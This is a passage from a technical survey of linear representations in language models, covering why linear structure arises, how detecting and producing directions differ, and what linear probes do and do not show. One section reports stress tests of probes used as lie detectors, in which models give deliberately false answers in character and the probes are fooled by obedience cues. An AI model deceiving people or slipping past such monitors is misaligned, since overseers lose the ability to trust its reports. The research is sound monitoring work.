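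Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, start from the training objective. They assume that a set of yes-or-no concepts underlies the text and that each possible next word corresponds to one combination of values. For example, the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty and leaves gender open. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" equal h · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), where h is the context's vector and γ gives a word's unembedding vector. If the odds of female against male are the same for royal words as for ordinary ones in every context that leaves gender open, then γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) have the same dot product with h in each of those contexts. The two vectors can therefore differ only in directions orthogonal to every such h.

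This assumption holds if gender is independent of every other concept, but Jiang and colleagues accept that this is too strict for real language. Their second argument uses contexts that determine the concept. If a context makes clear that the next word is female, the probability of "king" should be close to zero. The softmax function never gives exactly zero, so training with the usual cross-entropy loss keeps pushing the log-odds towards infinity. The vector γ(queen) − γ(king) could grow in many directions, but gradient descent tends towards the one that separates female from male contexts by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the contexts, so γ(woman) − γ(man) ends up parallel to γ(queen) − γ(king).

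The proof covers a simplified problem with a single concept and fixed context vectors. A second version trains both the context and word vectors but requires them to start perpendicular and equally long. In simulations with three to seven concepts and without these restrictions, the average cosine between difference vectors for the same concept was still between 0.97 and 1. In Llama 2, Jiang and colleagues found only partial alignment between contexts and words for the same concept. The model in the proofs has no layers, only a vector for each context that training can adjust freely. They conclude that linear structure does not depend on the architecture, but without layers, the proofs also do not cover anything between the input and the final state.

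Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture makes linear structure necessary. They assume that blocks add their outputs to the stream, that attention heads and the unembedding apply linear maps to it, and that the model uses the same weights at every position. Their theorem is about "communicable" features, which occur in more than one context and can be recovered from the output scores by a linear function. If w · h gives the feature's value in every context, then the vectors h for two contexts with the same value can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The information about the feature therefore lies in the same subspace in every context.

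This argument depends mostly on how it defines a feature. A feature that can be read with one fixed vector has a fixed direction, but that doesn't show that a model uses only features of this kind. An MLP block can respond to features that no single dot product recovers.

Saurez and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with remainders, with an MLP in place of its linear unembedding. In runs that did not arrange the numbers in a circle, the model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same states reached about 20 per cent. In runs where a circle did form, the probe succeeded too. This suggests that a linear readout encourages linear structure and that a nonlinear readout does not require it. But by this reasoning, the middle layers of an ordinary transformer should be freer than the last layer to use nonlinear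 codes, because they also feed into MLPs.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 factual relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. For each relation, they took the model's state s at the subject ("Miles Davis") in a middle layer and approximated the rest of the computation by a linear map, Ws + b, estimated from eight examples. They then used the map to edit s so that the model would give a different answer, such as "guitar" instead of "trumpet". The share of successful edits correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and object appeared together in the training data. The average success rate passed 90 per cent once pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, these thresholds held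 even early in training.

Stars and their constellations are an exception. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time when the prompt contained five examples, but only 44 per cent of the edits worked. These pairs had appeared together about 21 times on average. The model evidently encodes many of these facts without having one linear map that covers them.

Frequency may not be the cause, though. Successful edits also correlated with high accuracy (0.74), and frequency and accuracy are hard to separate because models are most accurate on frequent facts. "Linear" here means that the rest of the network behaves like a linear map on these inputs, which is a different claim from saying that features add.

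### From the last layer to the middle

Lee and colleagues object that Jiang and colleagues' proofs, like Park and colleagues' algebra, apply only to the last layer. Their survey cites one study, covering refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness and other traits, in which probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. The nonlinear representations in the survey came most often from the last layer. If the unembedding were the main cause of linear structure, one would expect nearly the reverse. Perhaps the last layers turn general information about the text into a prediction of one word, so that sentiment, for example, no longer needs a clear direction there. That might explain the weaker results in the last layer, but not why representations in the middle layers are linear.

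*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) proves that linear structure in intermediate layers is possible by constructing transformers that parse certain grammars and keep the grammatical symbols linearly separable in those layers. It does not establish how training would arrive at such a solution.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, do follow training, with a theory that covers every layer. They take two concepts, such as shape and colour, and compare the shift from circle to square among red shapes with the same shift among blue ones. If the concepts add perfectly, the cosine between the two shifts is 1. For networks without nonlinear functions, and data that meet certain symmetry conditions, they calculate exactly how training proceeds. With one hidden layer, the cosine ends up between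 its value in the raw inputs and its value in the training targets. For example, if those are 0.6 and 0.8, it ends up at 0.71. In a deeper network, the cosine changes steadily from layer to layer, rising if it is higher in the targets than in the inputs.

Small image networks and the vision transformer DINOv3 showed such a rise. In language models, however, the cosine peaks in the middle layers. The linear theory does not explain this peak, because it predicts a steady change from the first layer to the last.

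Yang and colleagues also prove that, in very wide networks, two common kinds of nonlinear function never improve a positive alignment and generally weaken it. They tested this on the language model Gemma 4 E2B by removing the nonlinear function from the last MLP block. This raised alignment in the final state for all 18 concepts they tried, such as the change from English to Spanish, but made linear probes only about one percentage point more accurate on average.

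There is also evidence that training on next-word prediction acts on concept directions well before the last layer. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed two Pythia models through training and trained linear probes for 12 properties, such as a word's part of speech. At each layer they measured how much of the loss gradient, which shows how changes to the state would affect the prediction error, lay along the directions the probes used. This share peaked before the probes improved fastest for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. Because the study looked only at directions that linear probes had found, it can't show whether training is more likely to produce them than a nonlinear code.

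## Why the direction that detects a feature differs from the direction that produces it

A producing direction is a vector that a layer or an experimenter can add to the activation to make a feature present or stronger. A detecting direction is a vector whose dot product with the activation measures the feature. A phrase like "the truth direction" can mean either. The arithmetic of superposition used the same vector, W_i, to produce and detect feature i, but when features overlap, the best vector for producing a feature is usually not the best for detecting it.

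### Two features in two dimensions

Suppose a two-dimensional state holds two features with strengths a and b:

h = a·u + b·v, with u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose h = au + bv, where a is how much a text is about France and b is how much it is about food. The producing directions are u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), and the cosine between them is 0.6. The dot product u · h is then a + 0.6b, so a text about food (b = 1) that never mentions France (a = 0) still scores 0.6 for France. To measure a alone, we need a vector whose dot product is 1 with u and 0 with v. The vector w = (1, −0.75) meets both conditions, so w · h = a for any b. The detecting direction w is about 37 degrees from the producing direction u, a cosine of 0.8.

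Because w = 1.56u − 0.94v, adding w to the stream to steer the model raises a by about 1.56 and, as a side effect, lowers b by about 0.94. The text becomes more French and less about food. The drop in b comes from the −0.94v term, which cancels b's contribution when we read with w.

When there are many features, reading them accurately requires each detecting vector to have a small dot product with every other feature's producing vector. Garg and colleagues show that this condition barely constrains the angles between the vectors. Suppose there is one unit vector c_i per feature, plus two more unit vectors, p and q, and all of these are nearly perpendicular to each other. Let feature i have the producing vector c_i + 3p and the detecting vector c_i + 3q. The dot product of a detecting vector with a producing vector is about 1 if they belong to the same feature and about 0 otherwise, so the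 readings are accurate. Yet the cosine between a feature's own two vectors is only about 0.1, while the cosine between any two features' producing vectors is about 0.9. Someone comparing the producing vectors for "cat" and "happy" would wrongly conclude that the model hardly distinguishes them.

This construction needs long vectors, here about 3.2 units. Garg and colleagues prove that if all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the readings are accurate, a feature's two directions must be nearly the same. A long detecting vector is also more sensitive to noise, because random noise in the state shifts its reading in proportion to its length.

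The same distinction answers a question about sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of features from activations. They have one set of vectors for reading and another for writing, and researchers have wondered which set holds the true feature directions. Garg and colleagues point out that a linearly represented feature can have both a reading direction and a writing direction.

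### What each method returns

Nobody knows u and v for a real model, so researchers estimate directions from example texts. The simplest method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept from the average of texts with it. In the example, if food is equally common in both groups, this gives exactly u. But suppose food is present (b = 1) in 80 per cent of the texts about France and in 20 per cent of the others. The difference in means is then

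u + 0.6v = (1.36, 0.48),

and adding it raises a by 1 and b by 0.6. The method returns a producing direction for everything that differs on average between the two groups of texts.

A linear probe returns something else. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, describe it through the Fisher discriminant, which has the formula

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance matrix of activations within each group. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the vector away from directions in which texts with the same label vary a lot. If both groups follow bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance, no other linear score separates them better, and logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, approaches the same direction given enough data.

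In the example, texts with the same label differ only in b, so the discriminant is orthogonal to v and is a multiple of (1, −0.75), despite the 80/20 imbalance. If we add random noise to the activations with a variance of 0.16 in every direction, equal to b's variance within each group, the best probe becomes parallel to u. It now measures a + 0.6b, because food has become useful evidence that a text is about France. With still more noise, the probe approaches the difference in means. Park and colleagues similarly warn that if French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could learn to use gender.

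Principal component analysis uses no labels and finds the direction in which activations vary most. In the example, this direction is u + v, with or without the imbalance. If b took the values 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1, the direction would point almost along v. Some steering methods therefore apply principal component analysis to the differences between paired prompts, which removes what the two prompts share.

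| Vector | Where it comes from | Dot product with h | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Difference in means, balanced texts | a + 0.6b | a rises by 1 |
| (1.36, 0.48) | Difference in means, unbalanced texts | 1.36a + 1.2b | a rises by 1, b by 0.6 |
| (1, −0.75) | Probe, no noise | a | a rises by 1.56, b falls by 0.94 |
| (1.6, 0.8) | Principal component | 1.6a + 1.6b | a and b each rise by 1 |

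Neuroscientists had the same problem with classifiers trained on brain recordings. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus noise, and a second sensor records only that same noise. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so it gives a large weight to a sensor that records no signal. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned against interpreting such weights as a map of where the signal is. They proposed multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, which shows how the recordings change with the classifier's output.

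Sadeghi and Becker show that applying this conversion to the discriminant gives back the difference in means. In the example, it turns (1, −0.75) into a multiple of (1.36, 0.48), not of u. So the conversion turns a detecting direction into a producing one, but it can't remove a correlation that was already in the texts.

### How far apart the directions are in trained models

Sadeghi and Becker tested three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They built a series of directions between a discriminant and the difference in means by adding different multiples of the identity matrix to Σ, which has the same effect as the noise in the example. They then measured how well each direction separated held-out texts and how much adding it changed the model's behaviour. To make the comparison fair, they scaled every vector so that it changed the model's predictions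 on neutral sentences by the same amount.

The directions that best detected truthfulness and sentiment gave a text with the concept a higher score than a text without it 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the difference in means. But the direction that best detected truthfulness shifted the models towards true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference in means did.

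The results for sentiment were less clear. The direction that best detected sentiment steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between the two did 27 to 56 per cent better. But that advantage disappeared in two of the three models when the texts for probing and steering matched, so it came largely from the mismatch.

A probe can also rely on parts of the activation that have little effect on the output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment that confined probes to subspaces where changes to the activation have large effects on the output. The probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, but their directions steered the model much better, often about as well as the difference in means. If many directions detect a concept almost equally well, high accuracy is a poor guide to which of them will steer the model.

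The difference in means can fail too. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Gemma 2-2B questions about real and made-up entities, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. The difference in means separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. They think the vector picked up differences in prompt structure, much as the difference in means picked up food in the example.

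They also report a cosine of only 0.12 between a direction that detects made-up entities and a direction that produces refusals. This is weaker evidence that detecting and producing a feature involve different directions, because "this place does not exist" and "I should decline to answer" are different features. One may lead to the other, but there is no reason for them to share a direction.

Cosine similarity is a poor test of the gap between detecting a feature and producing it. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports cosines of 0.01 to 0.09 between probes for the values a text emphasises and vectors that steer towards those values, and concludes that detection and control occupy different subspaces. But in Garg and colleagues' construction, a feature's two vectors can be almost perpendicular while both work perfectly. Galeone and colleagues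 also found that the cosine did not predict whether a behaviour could be steered. One of their vectors both detected and controlled whether the model put code-formatting marks around its output, yet it was nearly perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector for the same behaviour.

A steering vector may also fail because adding a vector doesn't work, whatever its direction. To control for this, *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) optimises a vector directly for its effect instead of deriving it from a probe or from averages.

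### Angles depend on coordinates

Rescaling a coordinate can change the cosine between the detecting and producing directions without changing any reading or any effect of steering. If we double the first coordinate of every state in the two-feature example, the producing direction u becomes (2, 0). The detecting direction has to become (0.5, −0.75) to give the same readings as before, because its first coordinate now multiplies numbers twice as large. The cosine between the two directions falls from 0.8 to 0.55.

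Yao and colleagues build their argument on this difference. If a matrix A changes the coordinates, a displacement v, such as a steering vector, becomes Av, while a readout w, such as a probe, becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw. A computer stores both as lists of d numbers, so they are easy to confuse. Comparing them by angle, or adding a probe to an activation, requires an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. The usual dot product is only one option. Some estimators also depend on the choice of inner product. Principal component analysis does, because stretching an axis increases the variance along it, but difference in means doesn't, because subtraction works in any coordinates.

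The two rules matter when someone transfers a direction from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of their three models. To transfer a steering vector from model A to model B, they applied the map from A to B. To transfer a probe, they needed the map from B to A, because a probe trained on A works on B's activations only after they are mapped into A's activation space. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of B's own probes, while the transferred steering vectors had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of B's own. Steering vectors did worse than probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, although most of these were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

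Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about a model should hold for every set of weights that computes the same function, so we can't simply use the coordinates the model comes with. If rewriting the weights without changing any output would make the claim false, the claim is about the weights rather than the model. This requirement doesn't rule out cosines in the residual stream, because the equivalent versions of a transformer described earlier differ by a rotation, and rotations preserve angles.

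In an attention head, the cosine similarity between two keys is not determined by what the model computes, because changing the weights can alter the cosine without altering the output. A head weights earlier positions using the dot products between the current position's query vector and each earlier position's key vector. Suppose we change the weights so that the first coordinate of every query is ten times larger and the first coordinate of every key is ten times smaller. All the dot products stay the same, and so does the model's output. But the keys (10, 1) and (10, −1), which had a cosine of 0.98, become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Many models encode positions by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates. Fewer weight changes then preserve the output, but each pair can still be scaled by a different amount, so cosines between keys can still change.

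KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored keys that have high cosine similarity to others, so it could discard different tokens in two such versions of one model. Yao and colleagues accept that KeyDiff works but dispute that cosines between keys can explain why. They also accept that the geometry of one trained set of weights is a fact about those weights, but they argue that anyone who wants to generalise from it should show that the same geometry appears in other training runs.

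### The causal inner product

In the two-feature example, we could use a and b as coordinates. Then u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Because these are perpendicular, the direction that detects each feature is the same as the direction that produces it. For a, both are (1, 0).

Park and colleagues construct an inner product for the last layer, called the causal inner product, to do this for real concepts. Training doesn't select an inner product there, because stretching the final states while shrinking the unembedding vectors to match leaves the probabilities unchanged. So Park and colleagues require that concepts which can vary independently be perpendicular. They prove that any inner product with this property makes a concept's measuring and changing vectors the same, which unifies their three senses of linearity.

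To find a suitable inner product, they assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to the formula

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Multiplying a measuring vector by Cov(γ)⁻¹ turns it into a producing vector. The assumptions still leave d numbers undetermined, one for each dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without claiming a principle for doing so.

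In Llama 2, they added a gender vector built this way to the final state for "Long live the", and "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word. In similar tests, the gender vector did not affect the choice between "king" and "King". Most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under the new inner product, which they took as evidence that it reflects the meaning of the concepts.

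Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that nearly everything is perpendicular under this inner product. Using it amounts to whitening the unembedding vectors, which makes their variance equal in every direction and pushes them towards right angles. If there were as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular. Even invented categories, such as "bleggs" for tokens a, b and c and "rubes" for tokens d, e and f, would then show the predicted right angles. Real models have fewer dimensions than tokens, but even random directions in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02.

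Golechha and colleagues tested this with the code from a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), which extends the theory to categories such as "animal" and "mammal". They found the same geometry for categories filled with random objects, and even for animal categories in an untrained, random unembedding matrix. The directions for joy and sadness were perpendicular, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions.

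The objection is right that perpendicular directions are not in themselves evidence of meaning. Park and colleagues found exceptions, where related concepts such as pairs of languages were not perpendicular, but these don't fully answer the objection. The French-to-German and French-to-Spanish vectors both subtract French words, so if their word lists shared French words, the vectors would overlap even if the word vectors were random. But Park and colleagues also computed each concept's direction with one word pair left out, and found that the missing pair usually aligned with it far better than random pairs did, which would not happen with random unembedding vectors. This is still evidence that the concepts have consistent directions, but a near-zero inner product between two concepts needs to be compared with a random baseline. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still treats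 values near zero as a sign that two concepts are separable.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, no longer relies on one fixed inner product and calls adding a probe to an activation a "type mismatch". Adding a multiple of the probe is the shortest way, in Euclidean distance, to raise the probe's reading by a given amount, but the shortest change can have more side effects than a longer one. In the two-feature example, adding 0.64w raises a by 1 with a shorter vector than u, but it also lowers b by 0.6.

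Dual steering is a method that measures the size of a move by how much it changes the probabilities of the next word. It adds the probe to the average unembedding vector, with each word weighted by its probability, and then finds the state that has this new average. This provably reaches the desired probe reading with the smallest change in the probabilities. In one test that steered a sentence towards third-person verbs in Gemma-3-4B, adding the probe directly gave much of the probability to the unrelated word "to", while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains".

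For a small step, dual steering again multiplies the probe by the inverse of a covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, but it weights each word by its probability in the current context. The direction that produces the feature therefore changes with the context, even when the direction that detects it is fixed.

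## What a successful linear probe shows

Researchers usually judge a linear probe by its accuracy on texts held back from training. Between about 2016 and 2019, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), work with probes produced a large catalogue of information present in models' activations, such as syntactic categories and sentence length. It is less clear what an entry in that catalogue tells us about the model. Suppose a linear probe predicts a property well. To conclude that the model represents the property, in the sense of computing it and using it in later steps, we also have to assume that:

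- the activation supplies the answer, and the probe hasn't simply learned the task from its training examples;
- the probe reads the property itself, and not something that happens to accompany it in those examples;
- the same direction still tracks the property in other kinds of text;
- later layers use what the probe reads.

Any of these assumptions can be false of a probe that is almost 100 per cent accurate.

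### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe for parts of speech could score well even if the model never sorted words into nouns and articles. If an activation makes it easy to tell which word the model has just read, the probe could learn a lookup table from its labelled examples ("dog" is a noun, "the" is an article).

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of this a probe can do. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech labels at random, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. The model has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them word by word. This is a control task. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang compared several probes on the first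 layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task. But the large MLP can memorise almost any labelling of words, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although the linear probe also memorised quite a lot. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). It may be more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

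*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that these control tasks don't look much like language. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so a probe does best by simply memorising each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalises probes that need a lot of data or a complicated rule to succeed.

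A control task also has to let a probe use the same shortcut as the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when an experimenter copies them into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well from position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

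### Properties that accompany the target

A random-label control can't detect when a probe is reading a property that merely correlates with the intended one. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) looked for a direction separating reasoning from factual recall in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, by comparing maths problems with trivia questions. In the first set of prompts, length alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.994, because the maths problems were longer. Matching the groups for length reduced that figure to 0.66. A single direction still separated the groups perfectly, and a probe trained on random labels stayed at chance. But a classifier given only the words in the prompts reached 0.991, so this experiment can't establish whether the direction tracks reasoning or mathematical vocabulary.

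Whether a probe picks up a companion property seems to depend mainly on its training examples. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, studied probes for sentiment in Amazon reviews, among other cases, and measured how much their scores also depended on negation or first-person wording. Negation tends to accompany negative sentiment in real reviews, while first-person wording has no such connection, yet the probes picked up first-person wording at least as much as negation. Training on data in which the two properties varied independently removed the systematic effect. Klein also found that equally accurate probes can mix the target and its companion in different proportions, so we can't use accuracy to decide which probe to trust.

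This matters most for truth probes, because many researchers hope to use them as lie detectors. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing linear probes for truth, lying or deception. They had three models answer questions as a flat-earther, a medieval physician, a Party member from *1984* and a dozen other characters. They kept only questions that the models answered correctly as ordinary assistants, and checked whether the probes scored the characters' false answers as false.

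Most of the probes initially had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every true answer in this test followed an ordinary prompt, and every false one followed a prompt assigning a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character. Von Klinski and colleagues then placed true and false answers after the same character prompt. One probe's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another's from 0.90 to 0.33, both below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

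They suspected that the probes were tracking something that usually goes with truth, such as obedience to instructions. To test this, they asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is incorrect but follows the instruction. All but one of the existing probes tended to score the incorrect answers that followed the instruction as more truthful, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39. The remaining probe did not, but it ranked answers backwards on some of the other tests.

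Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe on simple facts, adding examples in which the prompt orders the model to answer incorrectly. This probe scored 0.98 when both answers followed the same character prompt, and 1.00 on the obedience test and two similar ones. They acknowledge that the perfect scores are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to break those links. The character result is better evidence, since no characters appeared in the training data. Still, researchers can't be sure they have found every companion property. On Gemma 4 31B, for example, one existing probe passed the obedience test and the two similar ones almost perfectly, but scored only 0.17 with the shared character prompts.

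### Changing the property and watching the probe

Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so a probe that relies on a coincidental correlation in that source can still predict them correctly. A stricter test is to change the property in the input and check whether the probe's prediction changes to match. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) calls a property weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on held-out examples, and strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, also predicts it correctly on inputs altered this way.

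π0.5 is a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. A linear probe on an early layer predicted how much of the task remained, with an R² of 0.95. Changing the instruction from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate", with the same images, barely changed the probe's predictions, even though a robot that has been moving the pear has made no progress with the apple. The predictions probably depended on the images alone. Adding the probe's direction to the activations also failed to steer the robot.

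Bhardwaj and colleagues trained another probe at a later layer, this time including mismatched instructions labelled as "no progress". The new probe did respond when the instruction changed, but its R² on ordinary inputs was only 0.33. Its response to the instruction is also ambiguous, because a probe trained this way could learn to output "no progress" whenever the instruction doesn't match the pictures, without tracking progress on the task.

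### What a failed probe shows

A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a model lacks some information. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that a failure shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the layer and token position tested. A nonlinear probe, or a probe at a different layer or position, might succeed. Even the narrow conclusion requires a test sensitive enough to detect the direction if it exists. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) proposes a detectability threshold for deciding when a negative result is meaningful.

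A probe can also fail because the experimenter has chosen the wrong property. The best-known example is a small GPT model that learned to play Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. For another version, they removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the model could not simply have memorised games.

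Li and colleagues then tested whether the model's activations encoded the board. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. On an untrained network with random weights, the error was 27 to 29 per cent, so training seemed to have added little that a linear probe could find. Probes with a hidden layer had an error of 1.7 per cent on the trained model and about 26 per cent on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear.

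They also tested whether the model used this information. They adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the other colour, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors (illegal moves included or legal moves missed) from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

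In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested linear probes on the same model. Probes for black, white and empty were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, slightly below Li and colleagues' results. When the labels were instead "mine" (the discs of the player about to move), "yours" and "empty", accuracy was 91 per cent after the first layer and peaked at 99.6 per cent.

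A little algebra explains the gap. For an occupied square, let r be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when r × t is 1 and white when it is −1. If a network stores r and t on separate directions, a nonlinear probe can learn to multiply them and recover the colour. But no weighted sum of r and t gives their product, and if all four combinations are equally common, the product isn't correlated with either one. A linear probe for black and white can therefore learn which squares are empty but do little better than guess about the rest. About 53 per cent of squares were empty in Li and colleagues' data, so getting all of those right and half of the others would give an accuracy of 76.5 per cent, which is close to what both groups found.

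Nanda and colleagues then turned one of the opponent's discs into the player's own by adding the probe's "mine" vector for that square to the residual stream at each layer. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" vector, to erase a disc, reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. The vectors came directly from the probes, so here the directions that detected a feature also worked for producing it, which isn't generally true. The attention heads also showed signs of the distinction between the player's discs and the opponent's, with some attending only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

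The two sets of interventions worked about equally well, even though one relied on a nonlinear probe and the other on a linear one. They are good evidence that the model uses its record of the board, but their success does not show whether that record is linear. The model also does not seem to rely on the full board all the time. From about the middle of the game, it often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board. Changing the board still worked in this part of the game, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model combines several methods. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report that all seven language models they trained on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the board layout.

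Nanda and colleagues think the original result shows a danger of "projecting our preconceptions". The rules are the same for both players, so a model that has to find legal moves only needs to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, even though black and white seem the natural categories to someone looking at a board.

If we may redefine a property until a linear probe succeeds, no representation will ever count as nonlinear, because we could always define the property as whatever some direction measures. The labels "mine" and "yours" are more convincing than such a definition because they are simple, they make sense given the rules, and evidence from both the interventions and the attention heads supports them independently of the probe's accuracy.

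### What the probe reads and what the output depends on

The Othello probes found something the model uses, but in a language model it is harder to tell which parts of a probe's reading affect the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a truth direction in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was instructed to answer deceptively, then read factual statements and had to reply "True" or "False". The direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

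To break the direction into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 16,384 vectors, or latents. It approximates an activation h as a sum of latents d_i, each multiplied by its strength f_i on that input. If w is the truth direction, the probe's reading is then

w · h ≈ f_1 (w · d_1) + f_2 (w · d_2) + …

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents by the size of w · d_i, which measures how closely a latent lines up with the probe. They also ranked them by the sensitivity of the model's answer, meaning how much a small change in f_i alters the gap between the scores for "True" and "False". The two top-50 lists shared 7 latents, and the two top-200 lists shared 22. The overlap was between 11 and 14 per cent at every list size they report, far more than chance but still small.

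They then removed groups of latents from the activations and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists changed 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random latents changed 1 per cent. The model kept giving valid answers, so the removals had not simply broken it. The gap between the shared and probe-only latents was narrower when they ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing the shared latents changed 12.2 per cent of the answers and removing the probe-only latents changed 8.5 per cent.

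The paper's title suggests a sharper split between probe and model than these results show. Removing the entire truth direction changed 18 per cent of the answers, so the direction does affect the output. But a latent can line up perfectly with a probe and still contribute nothing because it is never active, so the latents that line up best are not a reliable list of what the model uses. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 latents using both alignment and activity, removing them changed 17.6 per cent of the answers, more than removing the 16 shared latents did. Removing the latents at the top of the sensitivity list changed only about 5 per cent, so that ranking was no better a guide on its own.

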